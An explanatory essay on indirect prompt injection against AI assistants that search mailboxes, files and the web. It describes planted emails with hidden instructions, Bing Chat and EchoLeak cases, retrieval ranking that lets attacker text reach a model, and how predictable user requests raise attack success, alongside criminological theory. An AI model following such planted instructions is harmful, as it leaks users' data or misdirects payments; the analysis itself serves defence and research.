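# How predictable use of AI assistants helps attackers who plant content in advance

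## How planted content reaches an AI assistant

Before answering a question or carrying out a task, many AI assistants look things up in a mailbox, a company's files or the open web. Anyone who can add text to those places can get it in front of the assistant. An attacker who can also guess what people will ask can write text to match and leave it there before they ask. This text is called planted content.

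At any large employer, somebody asks about parental leave every month. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how many weeks new parents get and how to apply. The official policy is in the company's shared files. The employee's mailbox also holds an unopened message with a subject line about changes to parental leave, which an outsider sent to many addresses at the firm weeks earlier. The assistant finds and reads both the policy and the message, then writes one answer.

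Planted content can reach an assistant through an ordinary workplace product. Microsoft's support pages list emails, files, chats, meetings and the web among the sources for Copilot, its workplace assistant, and access to work data is on by default for anyone with the add-on license. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, Copilot's search index covers the user's own mailbox as well as shared documents. Copilot shows employees only material they already have permission to open, but that includes their own email, whoever wrote it.

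*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden text meant for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. One example was an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority item changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the research does not show how often such attacks work.

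### From question to answer

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant searches the web, a mailbox or a document store and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. Matching keywords works for some questions, but it can miss a policy on "parental leave" when an employee asks about "time off when the baby comes". Assistants handle such questions with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

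Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, describe the usual arrangement. The system has an embedding for every document. When a question comes in, it computes one for the question too, and scores each document by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treating them as arrows in a space with many dimensions:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The model then gets the K highest-scoring documents, where K is a fixed number. Chang and colleagues used K = 5 in their experiments.

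The outsider's email only has to make the top five to go to the model along with the official policy, even if the policy ranks higher. The score measures only closeness in meaning, so a stranger's message about parental leave can score as well as one from the personnel department. Microsoft's commercial search also uses keywords and signals about whom the user works with, which might push a stranger's email down the list.

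Planted content has no effect until a request, called the trigger, starts this process. The trigger can be a question (as in this example), a particular phrase, or a scheduled task such as summarizing new mail every morning.

Some assistants also keep notes, called memory, from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saved a line from the outsider's email as a fact about the company's leave rules, that line could shape answers months after the employee had deleted the email. Many assistants also have tools, functions that let them send mail, book meetings or submit forms. *Agentic Browser Security*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser maker Brave, contrasts asking an assistant to summarize what a page says about flights to London with telling it to book a flight. An assistant without tools can harm the employee mostly through what the employee reads and then does, but one with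 tools could send the employee's personal details to a stranger by itself.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

The outsider's email might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant rather than the employee. If the assistant acts on it, the attacker has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if the user had given them.

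*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the idea that an attacker could plant instructions in "data likely to be retrieved" by a model. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on test applications that could read and send mail. In one test, the model copied part of the planted text into its memory and, after a reset, resumed the planted behavior when it read its notes. They also discussed targeting people who search for certain topics, which is close to exploiting predictable requests.

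SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software, and it has a good fix. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database can never run it as code. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that includes the employee's question, the policy and the outsider's email. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

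Developers label the parts of the sequence, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

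The confusion occurs even when nobody is attacking. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing jobs in which a user pastes in a text and then types a stray remark underneath, such as one about having slept badly. When only a line break separated the two, every model worked the remark into some of the edited texts, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line didn't help. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate for 19 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19.0% to 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-sol from 32.0% to 11.7%. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought both to zero.

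These figures can't be used to estimate the compliance rate, which is how often a model that has read planted instructions follows them. The stray remarks contained no requests, and the models mistook the user's words for document text, not the reverse. The experiment does suggest that models have little basis for telling sources apart when nothing marks the boundary between them, and that markers help a lot as long as no one is trying to defeat them.

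Could better training finish the job? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can't, for any model that handles instructions and data in one shared representation. Imagine a detector that has to sort passages into trusted and untrusted using only the model's internal numbers for them. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate any such detector can reach is

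error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of internal numbers lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At TV = 0.9 the best possible detector still gets 5% of passages wrong, and it reaches zero only when the overlap disappears. For single words the overlap is plain, since "should" has the same embedding in an employee's question and in a stranger's email. For the representations deeper in the model, which take in the surrounding words, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it. The formula also puts no floor under the error, which could be tiny. So the result counts against a guarantee of perfect separation, and it leaves a lot of room for models to get better.

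Models seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

### False statements

The outsider's email need not contain any instructions for the assistant. It might state, in the tone of a personnel notice, that leave applications now go through a new website. An assistant that passes this on has relied on the wrong document, even though it has kept instructions and data separate. The same problem can occur without an attacker. Microsoft warns users that Copilot can give outdated answers if someone points it at an old website or an earlier version of a file.

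Prompt injection and planted false information are easy to confuse because planted instructions can also produce false answers. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, but this was prompt injection because they instructed the model to deny it. With planted false information, the document itself contains the false claim, and the model repeats it while working normally. A filter that looks for commands will miss such a document. Removing the assistant's tools won't help much either if the harm comes when an employee types bank details into the wrong website.

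### Counting the harm

Planted instructions have to get through several stages before they hurt anyone, and multiplying the probabilities gives the expected number of harmful events:

**Expected harm = number of users × P(a user makes the request) × P(the assistant retrieves the planted text, given the request) × P(the model complies, given retrieval) × P(the system permits the harmful action, given compliance)**

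Here is the calculation for an imaginary company over one month. Every figure in it is invented.

| Stage | Invented figure | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose assistant could find the planted text | 10,000 | 10,000 users |
| The user asks about parental leave | 5% | 500 requests |
| The assistant retrieves the planted text | 60% | 300 retrievals |
| The model complies | 8% | 24 cases of compliance |
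| The system permits the action | 50% | 12 harmful events |

The model in this example does not follow the planted instructions 92% of the time, but the attacker still succeeds twelve times. Every stage can succeed in practice, as happened in EchoLeak, an attack that used a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user.

The calculation assumes that each user asks at most once a month, and it counts events but does not measure how bad each one is. For planted false information, compliance must mean that the assistant repeats the false claim. The chance that the system permits this is close to 100%, because the assistant is meant to answer questions.

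Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying a retrieval rate from one experiment by a compliance rate from another may combine results for quite different texts. Chang and colleagues criticize most earlier tests for skipping retrieval, for example by putting the malicious text in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email. Such a test can measure compliance, but not whether the text would be retrieved for an ordinary question. In their own measurements, the retrieval rate ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on how the attacker had prepared the text.

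How many users an attack reaches depends a good deal on where the attacker plants the text. An email has to reach each mailbox separately. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a single document in a shared store can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

Predictability mainly affects the chance that a user makes the relevant request and the chance that the assistant retrieves the planted text. In another invented example, the attacker knows nothing about what people at the company ask. They pick a topic that comes up for only 0.1% of users in a month, and their wording fits the actual questions so poorly that the chance of retrieval drops to 5%. With compliance still at 8% and permission at 50%, these bad guesses alone reduce the expected harm from 12 events a month to 0.02, or about one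 every four years.

An attacker who knows the request may also be able to make the assistant slightly more likely to comply, by writing planted instructions that blend in with the text. Panthi and colleagues found that remarks suited to the pasted text, such as a code comment typed after code, ended up in the edited version significantly more often in 17 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence, because the test was harmless and planted instructions may not work the same way.

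### The user's habits and the assistant's habits

Users are predictable in what they ask, how they word it and when they ask it. Expectant parents ask about leave, and staff who travel ask about expenses when claims are due. These habits determine how likely users are to make the request an attacker is counting on. They also make the planted text easier to retrieve, because an attacker who can guess the wording of a request can write text similar to it.

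An assistant is predictable in which sources it picks and how it reads them. If its ranking rule is fixed, the same question searched against the same documents returns the same top five every time. Its way of reading can be just as fixed. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) quotes Brave's finding that when users asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarize a web page, it passed part of the page straight to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. An attacker who knew this didn't need to know anything about individual users except that they were likely to ask for a summary.

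An assistant's sources can be predictable even when its user's questions are not. If it checks the same help page before every answer, an attacker only needs to get text onto that page. Predictable questions, however, don't help an attacker who can't add text to the assistant's sources. Thousands of employees may ask the same question about parental leave in nearly the same words, but if the assistant answers leave questions only from a folder the personnel department controls, it will never retrieve an outsider's email, however well the attacker guessed the question.

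## Routine activity theory and its record on online crime

Routine activity theory is criminology's main account of how ordinary habits create opportunities for crime. A burglar who knows that a family is out from eight to six knows when to break in. An attacker who knows what employees ask their AI assistant, and which sources it searches, has a similar advantage. Criminologists have disagreed since the early 2000s about whether the theory applies online.

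### Cohen and Felson's argument

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published the theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen so much since 1960, even though incomes and education had improved. The reported robbery rate more than tripled between 1960 and 1975. Most theories of the time were about why people turned to crime. Cohen and Felson assumed there would always be enough people willing to steal, and looked at what had changed in everybody else's daily life.

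Routine activity theory holds that a theft or an assault happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. A guardian is anyone or anything whose presence prevents the crime. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) points out that this need not be a police officer. A neighbor who is at home during the day can be a guardian just by being there.

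Since a crime needs all three, the crime rate can rise without more offenders. Cohen and Felson thought this had happened. More married women had taken jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty. The share of homes with nobody home at 8 a.m. grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Goods also became easier to carry off. The lightest television in the Sears catalog weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

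To test the idea, they calculated a "household activity ratio" for each year from 1947 to 1974:

household activity ratio = (married women with jobs, living with their husbands + households without a married couple) / all households

A higher ratio meant more homes likely to be empty and more people likely to be out among strangers. Cohen and Felson found that the ratio was positively related to the official rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary. This is suggestive at best, because many things rose in the United States over those years, and any two of them will be correlated whether or not one caused the other.

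The three elements on their own are close to a truism, because after any theft one can identify a thief, something worth stealing and nobody who stopped it. The theory becomes useful when it predicts where and when crimes will concentrate, which requires an account of what makes a target suitable. Criminologists usually list four qualities: value, inertia, visibility and access. Inertia is whatever makes a target hard to remove, such as the weight of a television.

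| Quality | A television in a house | An assistant user's data and permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What a buyer would pay for it | Bank details, customer records, the authority to pay a bill |
| Inertia | Its weight and size | Approval steps, limits on how much the assistant can send |
| Visibility | Whether a passer-by can see it | Whether an outsider can tell what people use the assistant for |
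| Access | An unlocked door and a quick way out | A source that outsiders can write to, and a tool that can send data out |

Inertia is the hardest element to apply to AI assistants. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022) report in *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* that some scholars measure it by file size, because a large file takes longer to steal and needs storage space. For an assistant, size matters less than whether anything slows or interrupts an action. Sending one bank account number is quick, but requiring a person to approve every outgoing message makes it harder.

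### Who could guard an assistant's user

In the parental leave example, the motivated offender is the outsider who sent the email. Routine activity theorists don't try to explain offenders' motives, so their approach is useful even when nobody knows who the offenders are. A few offenders may be enough. Majid Yar, in a 2005 article reprinted in Wall's *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), describes the common view of the internet as a "force multiplier" that allows one person with few resources to reach thousands of others.

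The target is the employee's data and permissions. The assistant is not worth stealing, but it can open the employee's files and perhaps send messages in the employee's name. An employee is therefore a more suitable target when the assistant can read the whole mailbox and submit forms than when it can only look up the holiday calendar.

Several people and organizations could act as guardians. The vendor can filter what the model reads and block some of its actions. The employer can choose which sources the assistant searches, and a website's owner can delete strangers' comments. The user can notice that something is wrong. The criminologist John Eck called people who look after a particular place "place managers", and Miró-Llinares and Moneva give janitors, bus drivers and waiters as examples. Employers and site owners have much the same role for a document store or a web page.

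An assistant can remove this last guardian. If the employee looked for the leave policy without an assistant, they would come across the outsider's email and might notice the unfamiliar address or a sentence that makes no sense in a personnel notice. An employee who asks an assistant sees only the finished answer. Miró-Llinares and Moneva discuss a suggestion by Vakhitova and Reynald that people can act as guardians online only if they know enough about their surroundings. An employee who has never opened the email knows nothing about it. If the assistant has tools, it may act on the email before the employee has read anything.

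The loss is easy to exaggerate, though, because people fall for phishing emails that they read themselves, and they can't see text that an attacker has made invisible. An assistant that links to its sources lets users check them, though they may not. A vendor's filter can also inspect every document the assistant retrieves, which no employee would do. So using an assistant replaces one guardian with others, and whether this makes the employee safer depends on how good the new guardians are.

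It is also debatable which protections count as guardians. Miró-Llinares and Moneva raise this question about antivirus software and firewalls, which could equally count as features that make a computer a less suitable target. A limit on an assistant's permissions is ambiguous in the same way. When testing the theory, two researchers who classify the same protection differently can report different results for "guardianship" from the same facts.

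### Can an offender and a victim meet online?

Routine activity theory explains where crime happens by where people are. Burglars, for example, break into houses near the routes they already travel, when the residents are out. Yar concluded that some of the theory's concepts apply to online crime, but that important differences between online and offline settings limit its usefulness.

Miró-Llinares and Moneva summarize his two main reasons. The first is that online places come and go, and there is no distance between them. The second is that time online is disordered, because people connect at all hours and their activity has no common rhythm. If every user is equally close to every offender at every moment, being near an offender can't explain why some users become victims and others don't. The objection is serious because it would mean that the theory's three elements couldn't be used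 to predict anything.

Defenders of the theory reply that a network can bring offender and victim together after a delay. Reyns, Henson and Fisher (2011), in *Being Pursued Online*, built on work by Eck and Clarke to adapt the theory to crimes without face-to-face contact. Miró-Llinares similarly argued that what an offender does online can remain there for victims to encounter long after the offender has gone, just as a phishing email has no effect until somebody opens it.

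Reyns and colleagues tested their version of routine activity theory on 974 college students and found that exposure, proximity to offenders, guardianship, attractiveness as a target and the students' own online misbehavior all helped to predict cyberstalking. The result for exposure is less clear than the others, because Ahmad and Thurasamy report a later reading of the same study in which exposure had no consistent effect. The study also has limited bearing on text that an attacker leaves for whoever happens to ask, since a stalker picks out a particular person.

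The reply fits planted content better than it fits stalking. The outsider's email does nothing until the employee asks about parental leave and retrieval puts the email in front of a model that has the employee's data and permissions. This is the meeting the theory requires, and it happens at a definite time and place, even if the attacker is offline.

Retrieval also brings back a kind of distance, because the assistant reads only the few documents closest in meaning to the question. Yar was right that physical distance doesn't matter here, but how close users are to a piece of planted content depends on what they ask.

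The disorder of time is a problem only if the attacker's text disappears before anyone asks. Suppose that a question comes up at random, at an average rate of r times a day, and that the planted text stays available for d days. The chance that somebody asks at least once while it is there is

P = 1 − e^(−rd)

If users ask a question once a month on average, a planted text that stays up for 10 days has about a 28% chance of being retrieved, and one that stays up for 90 days has about a 95% chance. For a question asked once a year on average, the chances are about 3% and 22%. These figures assume that the assistant retrieves the text whenever someone asks. Real requests are often more regular. If expense claims are due on the last day of the month, an attacker can plant the text the day before, leaving almost no time for anyone to find it. If the assistant runs a summary every morning, it will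 almost certainly retrieve the text within a day.

Part of Yar's doubt remains. A neighbor at the window can deter a burglar just by being there, but a guardian's presence has no effect on an email that is already in the mailbox. The guardian has to find the text, keep the assistant from reading it, or stop what happens after the assistant reads it. Strong defenses might still deter attackers from planting anything, but only if the attackers know about them.

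### What surveys of victims have found

Most tests of the theory on online crime are surveys. Researchers ask people what they do on the internet, how they protect themselves and whether they have been victims of particular crimes, then look for associations between their answers.

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, studied six kinds of cybercrime using one of the larger samples, with 9,161 people. They estimated the effects of value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship, controlling for the others in each case. Visibility clearly played a role. Results for accessibility and personal guardianship, meaning people's own knowledge and caution, varied. Value and technical guardianship, such as protective software, had almost no effect.

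Richer people were not noticeably more likely to be victims, and protective software didn't protect users. Both findings fit the theory poorly. Ahmad and Thurasamy found similarly uneven results when they reviewed about two dozen studies of hacking, malware, phishing, fraud and identity theft. Online shopping and banking were associated with a higher risk of several kinds of crime, but time on social networks generally did not predict phishing or fraud. Education was the most consistent predictor among personal characteristics, and better-educated people were more often victims of identity theft.

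Most of the studies found that posting personal information made no difference. Reyns (2015), in *A routine activity perspective on online victimisation*, even found that Canadians who posted accurate information were less likely to report phishing or hacking. One explanation in the review is that phishers buy or steal long lists of addresses and don't study anyone's profile. If so, a person's risk depends on whose customer lists they are on and very little on how discreet they are.

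*Exploring the Human Factor in Cyber-enabled and Cyber-dependent Crime Victimisation* (Akdemir and Lawless, 2020) combined the 2014/15 Crime Survey of England and Wales with 42 interviews and reached a compatible result. The interviews suggested that data breaches at large companies made people more likely to become targets of phishing, though the study did not measure this effect. It also found that people raised their own risk, for example by using insecure connections or streaming films from illegal sites.

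In their summary of earlier phishing research, three studies found that shopping, banking and similar activities raised the odds of becoming a phishing target, while two others found no association between online activities and becoming a phishing victim. These findings can both be true, because everyday activity may determine who receives the email while something else determines who falls for it. For planted content, the corresponding stages are retrieval and compliance, and a user habit that affects one need not affect the other.

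*Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization* (2023) is more favorable to the theory. It used a 2022 survey of 1,206 Virginia households to examine online fraud and theft. Particular activities predicted particular crimes, but time spent online was a poor measure of exposure. Protective habits accounted for part of the link between exposure and victimization, and the researchers concluded that the public needs more education about good practice.

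The evidence on protection is the least consistent. According to Ahmad and Thurasamy, most studies found no benefit from antivirus software, and in some, people who had it were victims more often. One study found that email filters lowered the risk of hacking and malware. In a Swiss survey, people with better digital skills were hacked less often but were victims of identity theft no less often. A survey of about 11,700 Americans, which measured skills with questions about privacy policies, scam calls and data protection, did find an effect on phishing. The Swiss researchers had asked whether people could fix problems with their phones, which is a weak test of whether they can spot fraud.

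Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, also found in a representative Austrian survey that levels of guardianship differed between victims of different types of cybercrime. This is another reason to doubt that guardians work equally well against every type. Antivirus software, for example, can't stop somebody from paying a fake shop or detect a false sentence in a personnel notice.

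### What these surveys cannot show

Nearly all of this research is cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person only once. A single survey can't establish whether the protection or the crime came first, and the order can reverse the apparent result.

In an invented example, none of 1,000 people has antivirus software, and 200 of them get a virus in the spring. Half of them then buy the software, as do 100 of the other 800. In the autumn, a researcher surveys everyone. Of the 200 people who now have the software, 100 had a virus that year, or 50%. Of the 800 who don't have it, 100 had a virus, or 12.5%. The software appears to quadruple the risk, although every infection happened before anyone bought it.

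Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show whether the precautions or the victimization came first. Ahmad and Thurasamy describe one by Guerra that used a large Dutch panel. People who had been victims took more precautions afterwards, as in the invented example, but the extra precautions did not lower their risk in the next round. So reversed order explains some of the strange results on protection, but it doesn't show that the protection works.

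Surveys can count only the crimes that victims know about. People usually notice when they lose money but may never find out that their data has leaked. Planted content would make this problem worse. An employee who typed bank details into a false leave website might eventually learn of the theft without knowing that the assistant had got the site's address from a stranger's email. A survey would record the case as fraud and miss the assistant's role, or not record it at all.

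The surveys also measure offenders only indirectly. Researchers have used hours online, or the number of strangers on a friend list, as proxies for closeness to a motivated offender. Ahmad and Thurasamy think these measures are too crude, and that researchers should measure what people reveal and which activities they take part in. Hours spent talking to an assistant would also be too crude. Someone who spends all day asking it to improve their own prose is barely exposed, while a single question that prompts it to search the open web may retrieve an attacker's page.

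### When attacks reach a network

*Daily Trends and Origin of Computer-Focused Crimes against a Large University Computer Network* (Maimon, Kamerdze and colleagues, 2013) avoided some of these problems by using machine records from 2007 to 2009. The records came from a system that detects and blocks attacks on the University of Maryland's network. The attacks included attempts to exploit software flaws, scans for open entry points and floods of traffic meant to knock computers offline.

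Maimon and colleagues expected more attacks during working hours than at night or on weekends, and found them. The University of Maryland's *Researchers Expose the Human Side of Cybercrime* reports that more than 50% of attacks occurred between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Those eight hours are a third of the day, so their hourly rate of attacks was more than twice that of the other sixteen. The researchers also found that when the number of network users from a foreign country rose, so did the number of attacks from internet addresses in that country.

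These records are better evidence than a survey that attacks vary with users' routines, because they don't depend on anybody's memory. They don't show why, though. More computers were switched on during the day, so there was more to attack, and some attackers may work office hours themselves. The link with users' home countries could come from the websites and contacts students had there, but the records can't confirm this. They also count attempts, most of which presumably failed.

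The daily pattern should look different for planted content. At Maryland, an attack appeared in the records when the attacker's machine contacted the network. With planted content, the attacker may have finished work weeks before an assistant retrieves the text. If the theory is right, retrievals should follow the working day, since they happen when people ask questions, but the times at which attackers plant the text need not. A security team that watches only for new suspicious documents could therefore be monitoring at the wrong times.

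### Three predictions about planted content

Applied to assistants, the theory yields three predictions that evidence could contradict.

**Attackers plant content where it will meet frequent and valuable requests.** Criminologists distinguish between places where crime happens because crowds pass through, such as a packed parking lot, and places that attract offenders because the goods are valuable, such as a jewelry store. Miró-Llinares and Moneva apply both ideas to the internet. For assistants, "summarize this page" is like the parking lot because so many people ask for it, while a question about where to send a supplier's payment is like the jewelry store.

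Leukfeldt and Yar found that value hardly matters, but it could well guide which topic an attacker writes about while having no visible effect on which user gets hurt. Surveys of this kind measure the value of a *person*, by things like income. Someone who plants a web page can't see who will ask about its topic, but can see which topics lead to payments. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments*, a set of interviews with security experts, separates an offender's choice of target from the choices made during an attack.

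Competition between documents could also make the prediction wrong. A very common question may have hundreds of good documents competing to be among the five the model reads, while an obscure one may have two. An attacker might do better with a question that fewer people ask but hardly anyone has answered. A fair test would compare the topics of planted texts with how often people ask about each topic and how much legitimate material exists on it. If planted texts were spread across topics regardless of either factor, the theory would have failed.

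**Exposure matters more than the user's carelessness.** Exposure means how often a person's requests lead the assistant to read text that outsiders could have written, and what the assistant can then do. Surveys moderately support this claim. Leukfeldt and Yar found that visibility was the clearest factor, and a breach at a large company can expose customers who did nothing wrong. But illegal streaming and poor digital skills raised the risk of some crimes, so carelessness does matter online in general.

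The better argument comes from how assistants work. A careful person can decline to click on a suspicious link, but can't judge a document that only the assistant has read. Two employees who ask the same question with the same sources and permissions should therefore face nearly the same risk of retrieving the outsider's email, however differently they treat their own inboxes. Carelessness can still matter elsewhere, for example if one of them approves every action without reading it or gives the assistant access to everything. The prediction would be wrong if harm varied widely between equally exposed users depending on how closely they checked the assistant's work.

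Guardians who act where an assistant retrieves content prevent more harm than warnings to users. A vendor or an employer can keep a stranger's email out of an answer about parental leave for the whole company at once. With a warning, each employee has to remember it every time and watch for something they can't see.

The research on online crime supports this only weakly. The one favorable result for email filters is consistent with it, since a filter acts before the reader does. The poor results for antivirus software are harder to reconcile with it, although they mostly concern programs that individuals chose for themselves, perhaps often after an infection. The Virginia researchers reached the opposite practical conclusion and favored public education, but their survey was about people who browse, shop and read their own email, and education can do more for them. Miró-Llinares and Moneva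 noted in 2020 that nobody had studied in depth how well forum moderators and other online place managers prevent crime.

The evidence that protecting places works is better offline. Miró-Llinares and Moneva cite reviews of such programs, which found that only a small part of the crime moved elsewhere and that crime fell overall. They knew of no formal evaluation of whether online crime moves in the same way. It might well move more, since an attacker whose emails no longer reach the assistant can easily try a calendar invitation or a web page. A fair test would have to count harm across all of an assistant's sources, because counting only emails would make a filter look successful even if it just pushed attackers from the mailbox to the calendar.

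## What usage logs show about regular use

An attacker who plants content needs someone to later make a request that retrieves it. AI companies have published figures on what people ask their assistants and when, and engineers have measured how often requests repeat. Requests are very regular across millions of users, but any one person's requests are much harder to predict unless that person has told an assistant to do the same job every day.

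### Topics

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper from OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort ChatGPT conversations by topic. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked for a piece of work such as a draft or a plan, and 11% did neither.

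The same three topics were still the most common in 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Multimedia, which includes making images, was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages. OpenAI now updates these figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026.

All these figures come from accounts that individuals manage for themselves, and they exclude Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* examines more than 10 million messages from business customers. Writing was again the most common use of ChatGPT, but coding and operating computer systems or other agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents.

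Such broad categories don't help an attacker much. "Seeking information" could cover both a question about parental leave and one about the Battle of Hastings, and no single planted page would be relevant to both. The 80% figure also overstates how much of this use could bring in planted content, since much writing help involves no search.

### Wording

Engineers study repeated questions because answering them costs money. If a new question means the same as an old one, a company can return the stored answer without running the model again. This technique, called semantic caching, usually finds matches by comparing embeddings, as retrieval does.

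Papers on semantic caching often say that about a third of queries resemble earlier ones. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) gives approximately 33% for both web searches and chatbot logs. *Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Liu, Atalar and colleagues, 2025) gives over 30% for queries to language models. The figure for chatbots originally comes from *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024).

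Gill and colleagues recruited 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students. A script on each participant's computer compared that person's past queries with one another, skipping any longer than 256 tokens. Across more than 27,000 queries, an average of 31% closely resembled an earlier query from the same person. Gill and colleagues took a separate figure for search engines, 33%, from older research.

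The original finding that a third of questions resemble earlier ones describes 20 people repeating themselves. It doesn't show that a third of questions resemble what other people ask. The result also depends on how much history there is to compare. The participants had used ChatGPT for 332 days on average and had sent about 1,350 queries each, so each new query had many earlier ones it could resemble. An outsider who hasn't seen a user's earlier questions can't tell which ones will come back.

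Repetition between people is much rarer when it must be word for word. In *InstCache*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the opening prompts in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They removed prompts that got very short replies, such as "hello", and identical prompts from the same internet address. Only 3.7% of the remaining prompts were repeats.

Zou and colleagues then tested whether they could predict prompts that nobody had sent yet. They trained a fairly small language model on 80% of the prompts and used it to list the most probable future prompts. On WildChat, the list contained 8.2% of the new prompts word for word, more than twice as many as a list of past prompts would have contained. On LMSys, a collection of conversations from two public chatbot sites, it contained 20.1%, even though the researchers had removed all duplicates. Both tests used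 only prompts shorter than 128 tokens.

In another test, Zou and colleagues trained the model on the first six months of WildChat and tried it on later months. The model's success rate declined slowly and steadily, which suggests that popular prompts stay popular long enough for an attacker to prepare for them.

Exact wording matters less for retrieval, which compares meanings. Zou and colleagues found that about 30% of a semantic cache's matches on WildChat paired questions that needed different answers. In one case, the cache matched a question about writing a blog post with one about setting up a blog site. Such matches are errors for a cache, but they might help an attacker, because one page could turn up for both questions. But a cache can easily hold a very long list of guesses, while an attacker has to get each text into a source that the assistant reads.

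Some repetition in these collections has little to do with how people naturally write. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), WildChat contains many prompts that differ only in a few details, and one template appears in as many as 81,196 conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports many duplicates, within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Some visitors may have been trying stock test questions. Templates make people's own wording seem more alike than it is, but anyone with a copy of a template knows its wording in advance.

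### Is coding more repetitive than conversation?

In *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the share of queries that a cache could answer at 55% for writing code, 45% for programming documentation and 12% for conversation. If these figures were right, attackers would find it much easier to prepare for programmers than for people who chat.

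However, the figures look assumed. Wang and colleagues call them "representative" of a system that handles 100,000 queries an hour, but don't name a dataset or describe a measurement method. To support the claim that code and documentation questions repeat heavily, they cite a 1999 paper on web caching and a 2006 paper on database testing, both much older than AI chatbots.

The general pattern is still plausible, because programmers share a limited vocabulary of commands and function names. But that shared vocabulary also makes different questions look alike. Wang and colleagues point out that a cache with a loose threshold can confuse a request to sort a list in ascending order with one for descending order. Even a measured hit rate for code could therefore include many false matches.

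### Timing

In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. They used automated classifiers to assign each conversation a topic, then ranked the topics by how common they were at different times.

On desktop computers, the top topic was work and career between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and technology at other times. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night. In *It's About Time*, a shorter post about the same data, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) also report that travel conversations were most common during commuting hours.

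Use also followed weekly and seasonal patterns. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them on weekends, so consistently that the researchers could tell from the rankings which days were weekdays. Conversations about relationships peaked on Valentine's Day, and some school subjects became less common in summer. On phones, however, health was the top topic at every hour and in every month.

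Costa-Gomes and colleagues published only ranks, so the size of these changes is unknown. A topic can rise from fifth place to second because many more people ask about it, or because three slightly more popular topics decline. An attacker therefore can't work out from the ranks how many extra relationship questions to expect on February 14.

The study also excluded users signed in with a business or school account. Employees would normally use such accounts to ask about parental leave or expenses, so the study provides the least evidence about the requests that matter most in a workplace attack.

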